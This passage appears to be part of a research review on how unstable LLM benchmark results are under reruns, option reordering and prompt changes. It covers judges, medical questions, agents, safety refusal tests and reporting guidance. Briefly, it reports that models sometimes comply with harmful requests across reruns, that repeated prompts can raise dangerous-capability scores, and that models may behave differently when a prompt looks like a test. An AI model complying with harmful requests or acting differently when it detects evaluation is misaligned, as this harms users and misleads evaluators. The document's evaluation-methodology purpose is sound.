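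Reruns keep the prompt and the scoring rule fixed, but two runs can give the same answer in different words, and a strict parser may accept only one of them. This risk is greatest for long replies and small for single-letter replies, such as those in Ok and colleagues' reruns of GPT-6 Luna.

The effect of separators remains unresolved. Settling it would require rescoring the stored replies with an LLM judge or human readers, as Hua and colleagues did for their templates. The same check would show how much of the gain from doubled prompts on standard benchmarks comes from replies that are easier to parse.

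## Tests in use: judges, medical questions, multi-step agents and safety tests

An LLM judge can correct the faults of fixed scoring rules, but redundant changes to its prompt can change its verdicts. Unstable verdicts can affect model rankings, public leaderboards and training rewards, because developers use judges for all three.

### Verdicts that depend on which answer comes first

A judge typically receives a question with two answers and picks the better one. Researchers test it by swapping the answers and asking again. A judge that picks whichever answer is listed first both times has chosen by position rather than content.

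In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off. They ran the swap test on 16 of them. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, where the answer key is human preference, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Both agreed with about 96% of JudgeBench's answer key, which leaves little room for flips.

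Other tests found higher rates. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries. When they had to name a winner, the flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Forcing a choice probably raises the rate, because a judge that finds two summaries equally good must still pick one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In the multilingual *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons on average. In 15.0% they chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and in 4.2% whichever came second.

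A judge's position bias can change with the material, so a developer who checks for it on one task can't assume that the result holds for another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first answer at a rate only 4.1 percentage points away from 50%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its verdict depended on their order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one.

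Rerunning a judge does not reveal this kind of bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues report that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored almost 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with themselves across reruns, yet their rates of choosing the first answer were 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%.

Those last two figures may overstate the bias. If every verdict names a winner, a judge whose rate of picking the first answer is 5.7 points from 50%, like Llama 3.3 70B's, must change at least 11.4% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, but the measured flip rate was 7.7%. Ties could explain the mismatch, because a judge that often declares a tie picks the first answer less than half the time even if it ignores position.

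The way researchers extract a verdict also affects the flip rate. Some test harnesses take the verdict from the probabilities for the judge's first token instead of letting the judge write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which judges would not have started their reply with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of verdicts taken from the first token and 47.5% of those taken from the full reply. The judges' accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions. Accuracy can stay the same because a verdict that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50%, as a stable guess does.

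Order also matters when models decide legal disputes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models rule on cases argued by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Eight of the judging models significantly favoured one position in the order. To rule out ordinary variation between reruns, the researchers cite how consistently the models ruled without arguments. This baseline is weak because opposing arguments may make a case closer and the ruling less stable across reruns. Repeating the full prompt unchanged would have been a better comparison.

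### How many verdicts are enough?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. This is a different measure from the share of questions whose verdict flips. On a question with this rate, two runs would disagree 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864).

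The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so the 13.6% combines the effects of order and sampling. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to numerical differences on the provider's servers, but order could also be responsible. GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question at temperature zero, as would happen if it always chose the same position, regardless of which answer was there.

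Majority voting makes the outcome more repeatable. The number of votes needed depends on how strongly the judge favours one verdict. The table assumes two possible verdicts and independent runs.

| Share of runs that give the judge's usual verdict | Votes needed for the majority to match it about 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 86% | 3 |
| 76% | 9 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | 65 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

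Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average to reach 95%, because the instability was concentrated in about half of the questions. Three votes would have been enough if 13.6% of verdicts had gone against the majority on every question. On 14 questions the rate was only 2.9%, and three votes were enough. On the other 15 it was 23.6%, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. A developer could save money by running every comparison a few times and adding votes only where the verdicts disagree.

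A judge's majority verdict may still be wrong. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions, and rewording the instructions changed the majority in 5 of 20 tests. However, Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Verdicts would probably be steadier where one answer is clearly better. Both judges are small, older models from one company.

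### Option order in medical questions

Most medical tests of how order affects answers use multiple-choice exam questions. They measure whether a model's knowledge is stable, but they are far from clinical practice, where clinicians are not given four possible diagnoses to choose from.

Small specialised models have the highest flip rates. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Reordering the options changed the 4-billion-parameter version's answers 59.1% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by as much as 27.4 points.

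A scoring fault may account for part of this drop. Moving the options without updating the answer key, for example, would produce one like it. The model scored 47.6% with a plain prompt. If that was the starting point, a drop of 27.4 points leaves 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet in a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, the same model averaged 45.1% over four orders. Some of the effect is probably real, because the researchers describe one question on which the model kept answering B while the options moved.

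Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy to 35.7% and made it favour certain answer letters much more. The researchers cite earlier work showing that the order of such examples can also change accuracy.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar drop for a general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini. Shuffling the options cut its average accuracy on three medical benchmarks from 77.3% to 38.5%, and it chose the same option before and after the shuffle only 39.3% of the time. These results are hard to believe because a related model, GPT-4.1 mini, kept its answer in all four orders about 80% of the time when Hanna and Feng rotated the options in MMLU questions.

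*SurgiQ* (2026) found much smaller effects with likelihood scoring. It tested 35 open models on 13,055 surgical questions, and shuffling the options changed accuracy by less than three points for most of them. MedGemma-4B's accuracy, for example, rose from 44.1% to 45.4%. These are net changes, so they can hide many individual answers that flipped. The accuracy of TxGemma-9B-Chat, a specialised model, rose from 28.8% to 43.5%, which is too large a difference to be chance.

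Instability can also reveal that a model is guessing. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), models rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Shuffling the options changed 77% of MedGemma's ratings and 57% of those from InternVL, a general model. Most changes were from one wrong answer to another, and rewording the question left most answers unchanged. Qwen changed 99% of its ratings, but over half of all its answers moved to an option such as "none of the above" that the researchers had added. Adding an option changes the question itself, so this figure is weak evidence about the effect of order.

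Leading general models do better, though the order of the options still affects some of them. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran medical multiple-choice benchmarks once in the original order and twice with shuffled options. Smaller models generally varied more than larger ones. The study also repeated one small benchmark, M-ARC, on three leading models without changing the order. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scores, in percentage points.

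| Model | Gap with different option orders | Gap with the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

Grok 4 seems sensitive to order. For the other two models, the extra two or three points could easily be chance, because the benchmark is small and was run only a few times.

### Medical advice that changes between runs

Treatment decisions are closer to real use than exam questions. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers gave four general models the records of 107 past cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancer and asked each model for a treatment recommendation four times per case. On average, a repeated answer differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

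Gemini 3 Pro's answers varied less than GPT-4o's but matched the hospital team's decision in slightly fewer cases (72, compared with 78 for GPT-4o). This small difference gives no reason to trust Gemini's advice more for its consistency. The study was retrospective, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

More constrained questions give steadier answers. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* tested four recent models on the blood disorder thalassemia. Their answers were consistent across sessions for 93% to 95% of questions with a single correct option and 72% to 84% of multiple-choice questions. Older results vary more widely. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites a breast cancer study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, and a head and neck cancer study in which Claude 3.5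 Sonnet was consistent every time.

The way a patient writes can also change a model's medical advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the gender or tone in descriptions of patients while keeping the clinical situation the same. Models and physicians then recommended self-care, a visit or further medical resources. The models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did. The comparison shows that experts can largely ignore these changes, and it draws on a large sample of 7,356 physician annotations and 226,191 model responses.

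The evidence on rewording medical questions is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that older models such as GPT-3.5 coped with simple synonyms but often failed when sentence structure changed or the prompt contained misleading context. Misleading context adds information to the question, so it tests more than rewording. Some of the synonyms were also poor. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

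### Small flips over many steps

An agent that books a flight or fills in a form makes a series of choices, so a small chance of a flip at each step adds up. If the chance is 7% per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one change in n steps is:

P(path changes) = 1 − (1 − 0.07)ⁿ

This gives 30% after five steps and 52% after ten.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how quickly such changes build up. They tested ten decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass without writing anything, on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded website tasks. They compared the paths each model took when the options at each step came in different orders. By step 10, two orders led to different paths more than half of the time for nine of the ten models. For the most stable model, the paths differed 46.6%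 of the time, which corresponds to about 6% per step if the steps are independent.

Flips at different steps are unlikely to be exactly independent. Some tasks have many unclear choices and others almost none, which concentrates the flips in fewer tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have a 14% chance of a flip at every step and the other half have none. The average is still 7% per step, but only 39% of paths change within ten steps. In live use, an early change also takes the agent to a different page with different options. The agent may then recover by another route or get further from its goal, so a changed path doesn't always mean a failed task.

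Accuracy also suffered. Liu and colleagues counted a model as successful in the worst case only if it succeeded under every order they tried. By the fifth step, eight of the ten models had a worst-case success rate less than half their average. For Mammoth 27B, the most robust model in their earlier tests, the worst-case rate was 88.8% of the average at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

They also report that longer lists of options make the problem worse. In the worst case, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of this drop comes from the method. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so a model had to be right in all 151 orders to pass the longer test but in only four to pass the shorter one.

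Agents can use decision models as components, for example to choose the next tool. But most of these models are small, and none reasons before choosing. A leading general agent can reason and check its progress between steps, so the results do not show how often such an agent changes its path.

### Refusals and bias scores

Safety testers often send a harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

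With five runs at each temperature, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes come from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share over all 20 runs was 32% with one judge and 27% with another.

Most of the instability seems to concern borderline requests. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89% (about 100) were unstable, meaning that no label appeared in at least 80% of runs. All 15 requests related to self-harm were stable. Llama 3.1 8B had about 125 unstable requests in total, so if these figures describe the same model, its refusals were fairly stable on most other subjects.

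One refusal in a safety test doesn't show that a model will always refuse. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request in 5% of runs. A single test will miss this 95% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. If 10,000 users each sent the request once, about 500 would get a harmful answer. Running hundreds of different requests once each can still give a good estimate of the overall refusal rate, because chance errors on individual requests partly cancel out.

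Majority voting does not help in safety tests because it hides occasional compliance with harmful requests. Larsen treats a request's most common label as the truth and finds that one run of Llama 3.1 8B matches it 92.5% of the time. By that standard, a request that the model refuses 17 times and answers three times counts as refused. When a request could lead to serious harm, the three answers matter more than the 17 refusals, so testers should report how often the model complied.

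Tests for social bias are much more sensitive to order than to reruns. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on questions about people, such as which of two groups in a story uses drugs when the story doesn't say. Swapping two of the three options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the type of bias. Rerunning ten configurations in differently composed batches changed only 0.52% of answers.

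Order can reverse the conclusion of a test. In one part, the models received two sentences and had to say whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes for almost every pair, so it appeared to recognise the stereotype every time when the stereotypical sentence came first and almost never when it came second. An auditor who tried only one order could have confidently reported either result, depending on the order chosen. The average of the two orders is close to 50%, which looks like neutrality although the model answered yes almost every time.

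A low flip rate can also be misleading. The decision model Jev changed at most 2.1% of its answers on the three-option questions. But when the story didn't give enough information to decide, it chose "can't answer" 99.5% of the time, so it had little opportunity to flip. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite another study in which swapping "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers.

Neither study measures how often models deceive users or break rules while working as agents. Tests of these behaviors involve long runs with many choices, so the result of one run may be less repeatable than a single refusal.

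### How much the remedies remove

When a model judges two texts against each other, the usual remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. This removes a consistent lean towards one position but leaves a pair undecided when the verdict changes. At the median flip rates that Norman and colleagues found, 9% to 17% of comparisons would be undecided, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 on summaries, more than half would be.

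Running each comparison in both orders also doubles the number of model calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a judge's verdict would change in the other order, using its hidden states from the first. For all four judges tested, the classifiers predicted this better than methods based on the judge's visible output. A developer could use such a classifier to decide which comparisons need a second run, but only if the judge's hidden states are accessible.

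A majority vote over four orders raised MedGemma's exam accuracy modestly, from an average of 45.1% to 49.0%.

Written reasoning has mixed effects. Letting judges write a reply roughly halved the flip rate in the comparisons Villuri and colleagues examined, but almost half of the verdicts still changed. Reasoning lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9% and doubled its bias towards certain letters. In the social bias tests, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate from 18–27% to 40–67%, depending on the category.

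The Qwen result may partly reflect the test setup. More than half of the model's reasoning outputs hit the 4,096-token limit, although the researchers report that the answer almost always came before the cutoff. Another reasoning model in the same study, gpt-oss-20B, flipped on only 2.5% to 6.4% of questions. So reasoning doesn't always make answers unstable, but developers can't assume it will stabilise them.

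Changing how a model processes its options is more reliable. Liu and colleagues stopped their own small decision model from using one option when processing another, as Set-Based Prompting does. This eliminated order sensitivity. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points without retraining, but there was no average loss when they trained the model this way. Training on shuffled options had little effect. Khan and L reduced Laya's flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2% by training it on shuffled examples, but they attribute only a small part of the improvement to the shuffling.

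Even this protection covers only what the model treats as options. Von, a decision model designed to ignore option order, never changed its answers to the three-option bias questions when the options were reordered. But in the test with two sentences, its average probability of identifying the stereotypical one rose from 43% when that sentence came first to 59% when it came second. The sentences were part of the text Von had to judge, and the order of that text still affected its computation.

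## What evaluations report, and what they should report

Evaluations usually report a benchmark score as a single percentage. Published results often leave out the prompt, the number of runs, the scoring method and any measure of how much the answers vary, which readers need to judge whether the score would hold if the answer options were reordered or the test were rerun.

### What developers and leaderboards publish

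Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, evaluation software and community submissions. They checked whether each record contained the basic settings needed to rerun the test. They required the temperature and maximum reply length for every test, plus the evaluation's plan and limits for tests of agents. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

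Developers reported the fewest settings. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported 0.0%.

These figures may overstate how much developers withhold, because a database record can lack a setting that the original document describes in prose. Some models also don't accept a temperature setting, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues found with OpenAI's o4-mini, so there is none to report. But the check is easy to pass, since a record can do so without giving the number of runs or the order of the options.

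Details can also get lost between a developer's report and its readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, page 253 of the card explains that coding scores are averages over five trials at default sampling settings, unless otherwise noted, and that rivals' scores come from the rivals' own publications. R&D World (2026) reprinted scores from this card and from OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5 in a table of single numbers without error bars.

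Averaging five trials is better than reporting one, but at the median ratio of variances that Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured, it narrows a confidence interval by only about 11%. Repeated trials of one prompt also don't measure how the model would do with a different prompt.

The reprinted table shows how much the setup can affect a score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%, but GPT-5.5 was run with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Because the setups differed, Fable 5's 0.9-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model.

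Outside evaluators also handle the same model's refusals differently. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test prompts, some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others counted its refusals or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and refuses 50, and an older model would get 30 of those 50 right. The model scores 84.2% if the evaluator drops the refusals, 80% if they count as failures and 83% if the older model answers the refused questions.

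Anthropic publishes some results under more than one prompt. In a later card, it reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Those instructions add information, so the change isn't redundant, but the comparison shows that a developer can report how a result depends on the prompt.

Leaderboards often run on shared software that makes some reporting easy. Kübler and colleagues note that the widely used LM Evaluation Harness calculates a standard error for each benchmark and saves the score for each question. That standard error accounts for the limited number of questions but not for the choice of prompt or option order. According to Parupudi, common evaluation code uses likelihood scoring by default, and papers often don't state whether they used it.

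### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format, and it lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want evaluators to report how results change when they reword instructions, alter data formats or reorder fields.

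Their evidence comes from 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task run five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real faults such as timeouts but failed after a harmless rewording. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary.

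They also explain why average accuracy is not enough. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, so its user can learn which tasks not to give it. The other fails on different tasks each time, so its user can't do this.

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population.

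The report also proposes a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, a model of this type sets the chance p of a correct answer by:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

This can give narrower intervals, but only if its assumptions fit the data. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. But they answered individual questions more consistently on the table problems, which the averages don't show.

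The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) has broader official backing. The Network's members are the European Union and government institutes from nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. In July, the UK AI Security Institute announced the document as the Network's first guidance of this kind in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

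The guidance recommends running each question several times, reporting standard errors or confidence intervals, and recording the prompts, sampling settings and provider. It recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It does not include shuffling answer options or comparing equivalent wordings. It also does not cover tests of refusals, behavioural tendencies or agents, so its advice on worst cases does not extend to the safety tests in which a single bad reply can matter most.

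### Proposals for better reporting

The least controversial proposal is to group all the answers to a question when calculating error bars. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per question, then calculating intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers. The pilot also provides an estimate of the variance ceiling, which shows whether more runs would help.

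When comparing two models or two versions of a prompt, the evaluator should match the results question by question. Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of such a test shows how many questions this takes. Let p be the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about:

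N = 6.2 × p / δ²

If p is 10%, detecting a drop of one point takes about 6,200 questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions can reliably detect drops of 2.5 points or more, so smaller gaps on it deserve little weight even when the harness is identical.

Another proposal is to test many wordings and report the average score or the full distribution. Parupudi credits Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) with showing that one prompt gives only a single point from such a distribution. The average is a better guide to what a varied group of users will experience, if the tested wordings resemble theirs, but it doesn't show whether individual answers are stable.

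Hanna and Feng propose publishing flip rate and recall spread next to accuracy because each of the three can change without the others. They calculate confidence intervals for both by resampling questions 10,000 times. They also report accuracy twice, once counting unreadable answers as wrong and once leaving them out. This takes little effort and helps catch scoring faults, because a large gap between the two figures is a reason to check the parser. Evaluations should still report a rerun baseline beside flip rate.

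Parupudi wants leaderboards to publish each model's range of scores across reasonable settings and the share of questions it gets right under all of them. Both figures depend on how many settings the evaluator tries, so they are comparable only between models tested with the same questions and settings.

Parupudi also suggests comparing two models only on questions that both answer stably. This suggestion is less convincing because it would ignore almost all of the evidence. Only 75 of 3,679 questions met the condition for the top two models in that experiment, and testing more settings would leave even fewer. The excluded questions still matter, because a model that answers correctly in most settings is better than one that does so in few, even if neither is stable.

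### Should evaluators report these measures routinely?

The main argument for routine reporting is that users word prompts and order options differently, so a score from a single prompt applies to few of them. A developer who chooses a model for its one-point lead may not realize that the lead could depend on the evaluation harness. In Parupudi's experiment, switching from the reference configuration to another reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs on average. The two likelihood configurations, which hid the options, cannot explain most of these reversals. Even if both had produced the ranking least similar to the reference in the experiment, the other configurations would still have reversed about 27% of pairs on average. Unreadable replies may account for some of those reversals.

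Routine tests would often show little change in a model's answers, as Ok and colleagues found for GPT-6.1 Sol. But GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, changed its answers far more often, so an evaluator can't assume that a model is stable because a related one is.

Cost is the most obvious objection. The Network's guidance acknowledges that outside evaluators often have small budgets, and leaves open which practices they should give priority. Zhou, Wen and colleagues offer a way to divide a budget between new questions and more runs. If a new question costs c_q, a run costs c_r, W is the within-question variance and B is the variance between questions, the best number of runs is:

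R = √((W/B) × (c_q/c_r))

They use a W/B ratio of 0.28 for their programming test. If writing and checking a question costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per question is about five; if it costs four times as much, one is enough. The formula is meant to make the average score precise, but measuring how often answers change takes at least two runs per question, whatever the costs.

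Another objection is that there is no agreed standard set of changes, so a developer could choose mild ones and advertise a robust model. This is a serious problem for paraphrases and prompt formats, which can be varied endlessly. It is much less serious for option order, because the four rotations of a four-option question put every option in every position exactly once and leave a developer little to choose from.

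Evaluators may also mistake scoring faults for fragility, as Hua and colleagues argue earlier research did. Errors in an answer key can distort other measures of reliability. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, agents' confidence matched their results better in almost every case. A confident agent with a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Evaluators can limit the problem by saving every reply, publishing the number of unreadable ones and having people check a sample of the flips.

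Finally, scores from new methods could be hard to compare with older ones, which is a reason to report new measures alongside the traditional score instead of replacing it. Under the Network's guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the purpose is to find each model's best performance.

On balance, the case for routinely testing reruns and option order is strong, because there are few changes to try and a sample of questions is enough. The case for routinely publishing the range of scores across different wordings is weaker until evaluators agree on which wordings to use.

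### Tests of dangerous capability

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into a computer network. A person with harmful aims can try many prompts and keep whatever works, so evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance rather than measure its typical performance. This process is called *capability elicitation*.

If an evaluation is meant to measure what a model can do, a higher score after adding only redundant text shows that the first score was too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored six points higher on Greenblatt's competition mathematics problems when it was given five copies of each. If the same happened on a test of dangerous capabilities, the single-copy score would understate the model's ability by six points, and anyone could get the better performance by pasting the problem in repeatedly.

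Prompt repetition is easy to add to elicitation, but it does not replace letting the model reason, which helped GPT-5.1 far more on the PISA questions. Repetition is most useful when the evaluator has to limit reasoning. It can also make a prompt look artificial, and the Network warns in its guidance that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. An evaluator should therefore read some of the replies before trusting a change in the score.

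Picking the best of many prompts can also overstate a capability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and for each of 30 questions, whether the model answers correctly is a coin toss every time. The standard deviation of the score across prompts is √(30 × 0.25), or about 2.7 points, so the highest of the 20 scores will be about five points above the average by luck alone.

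The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another. As a starting point, the Network recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With only 100 questions, however, the final score would come from 20 to 30 questions and have a very wide margin of error.

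Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters more than the average when someone misusing a model can check whether an attempt has worked. Someone who relies on a model every day has more use for the chance that every run is right. The same benchmark can serve both purposes, but a report should state which of these figures it gives.

Tests of refusals need the worst case too, across wordings as well as reruns, even though they measure behaviour and not capability.

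### A protocol for 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 four-option questions and wants to measure both chance variation and the effect of option order. Asking each question in all four rotations of its options, with three runs of each, takes 12,000 calls instead of 1,000. At one cent per call, the cost rises from $10 to $120. For a reasoning model at 50 cents per call, it rises from $500 to $6,000.

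Repeating only a random subset of the questions gives most of the same information with far fewer calls. The evaluator first asks all 1,000 questions once with the options in their original order, then tests the other 11 combinations of rotation and run on 200 questions drawn at random. This takes 1,000 + 200 × 11 = 3,200 calls. The evaluator keeps questions with options such as "all of the above" in the main test but excludes them from the draw, because rotation can change what those options mean.

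Evaluators should choose the subset of questions at random. Methods for shortening benchmarks often keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, and Parupudi found that these were unusually sensitive to the harness. On average, the 100 most discriminating questions were unstable for 96% of models, compared with 85% for the whole benchmark. A subset chosen that way would make a model look less stable than it is.

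Suppose the 12 answers to each of the 200 questions show the following pattern.

| Questions | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| 139 | Always right |
| 21 | Always the same wrong answer |
| 16 | Right in three rotations, and the same wrong answer in every run of the fourth |
| 24 | Two answers that alternate at random, one in 60% of runs and the other in 40% |

The 12 answers to a question form 66 pairs, 12 with the same option order and 54 with different orders. For the 24 random questions, the answers disagree in 48% of pairs of either kind, which adds 5.8 points to both averages (24/200 × 0.48). For the 16 questions that depend on order, the answers never disagree when the order is the same and disagree in half of the pairs when it differs. This adds 4.0 points to the average for pairs with different orders (16/200 × 0.5).

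So two identical runs disagree on 5.8% of questions, and two runs with different orders disagree on 9.8%. The 4.0-point difference is the effect of order. The ordinary flip rate, calculated from one run of each rotation, would be about 18%, and more than half of those flips would come from the random questions.

Resampling the 200 questions, with all 12 answers to each kept together, would give the 4.0-point figure a margin of error of about ±2.0 points. The full set of 12,000 calls would reduce this to ±0.9. The accuracy score's margin would shrink only from ±2.4 points to about ±2, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

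If the model scored 81.2% on the main test, and 10 of the 16 order-dependent questions went wrong with the correct option at D and two at each other letter, the published line could read:

> The model's accuracy was 81.2% (95% interval 78.8 to 83.6) on 1,000 questions, each run once with the options in their original order. On a random 200 of these questions, each run three times in each of four option rotations, average accuracy was 81.5%, and the model answered 69.5% of the questions correctly all 12 times. Two identical runs disagreed on 5.8% of questions and two runs with different option orders disagreed on 9.8%, so the effect of order was 4.0 points (95% interval 2.0 to 6.0). The recall spread was 1.7 points. Four of the 3,200 replies were unreadable and were counted as wrong. The prompt, model version, provider, sampling settings, scoring code and all replies are available.

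An evaluator who found no clear effect of order could stop there. In this example the interval excludes zero, so it would be worth asking the other 800 questions once in each of the three remaining rotations. That adds 2,400 calls, for a total of 5,600, which is less than half the number in the full design. For a test of dangerous capability, running the 200 questions once more with the prompt doubled would add only 200 calls.
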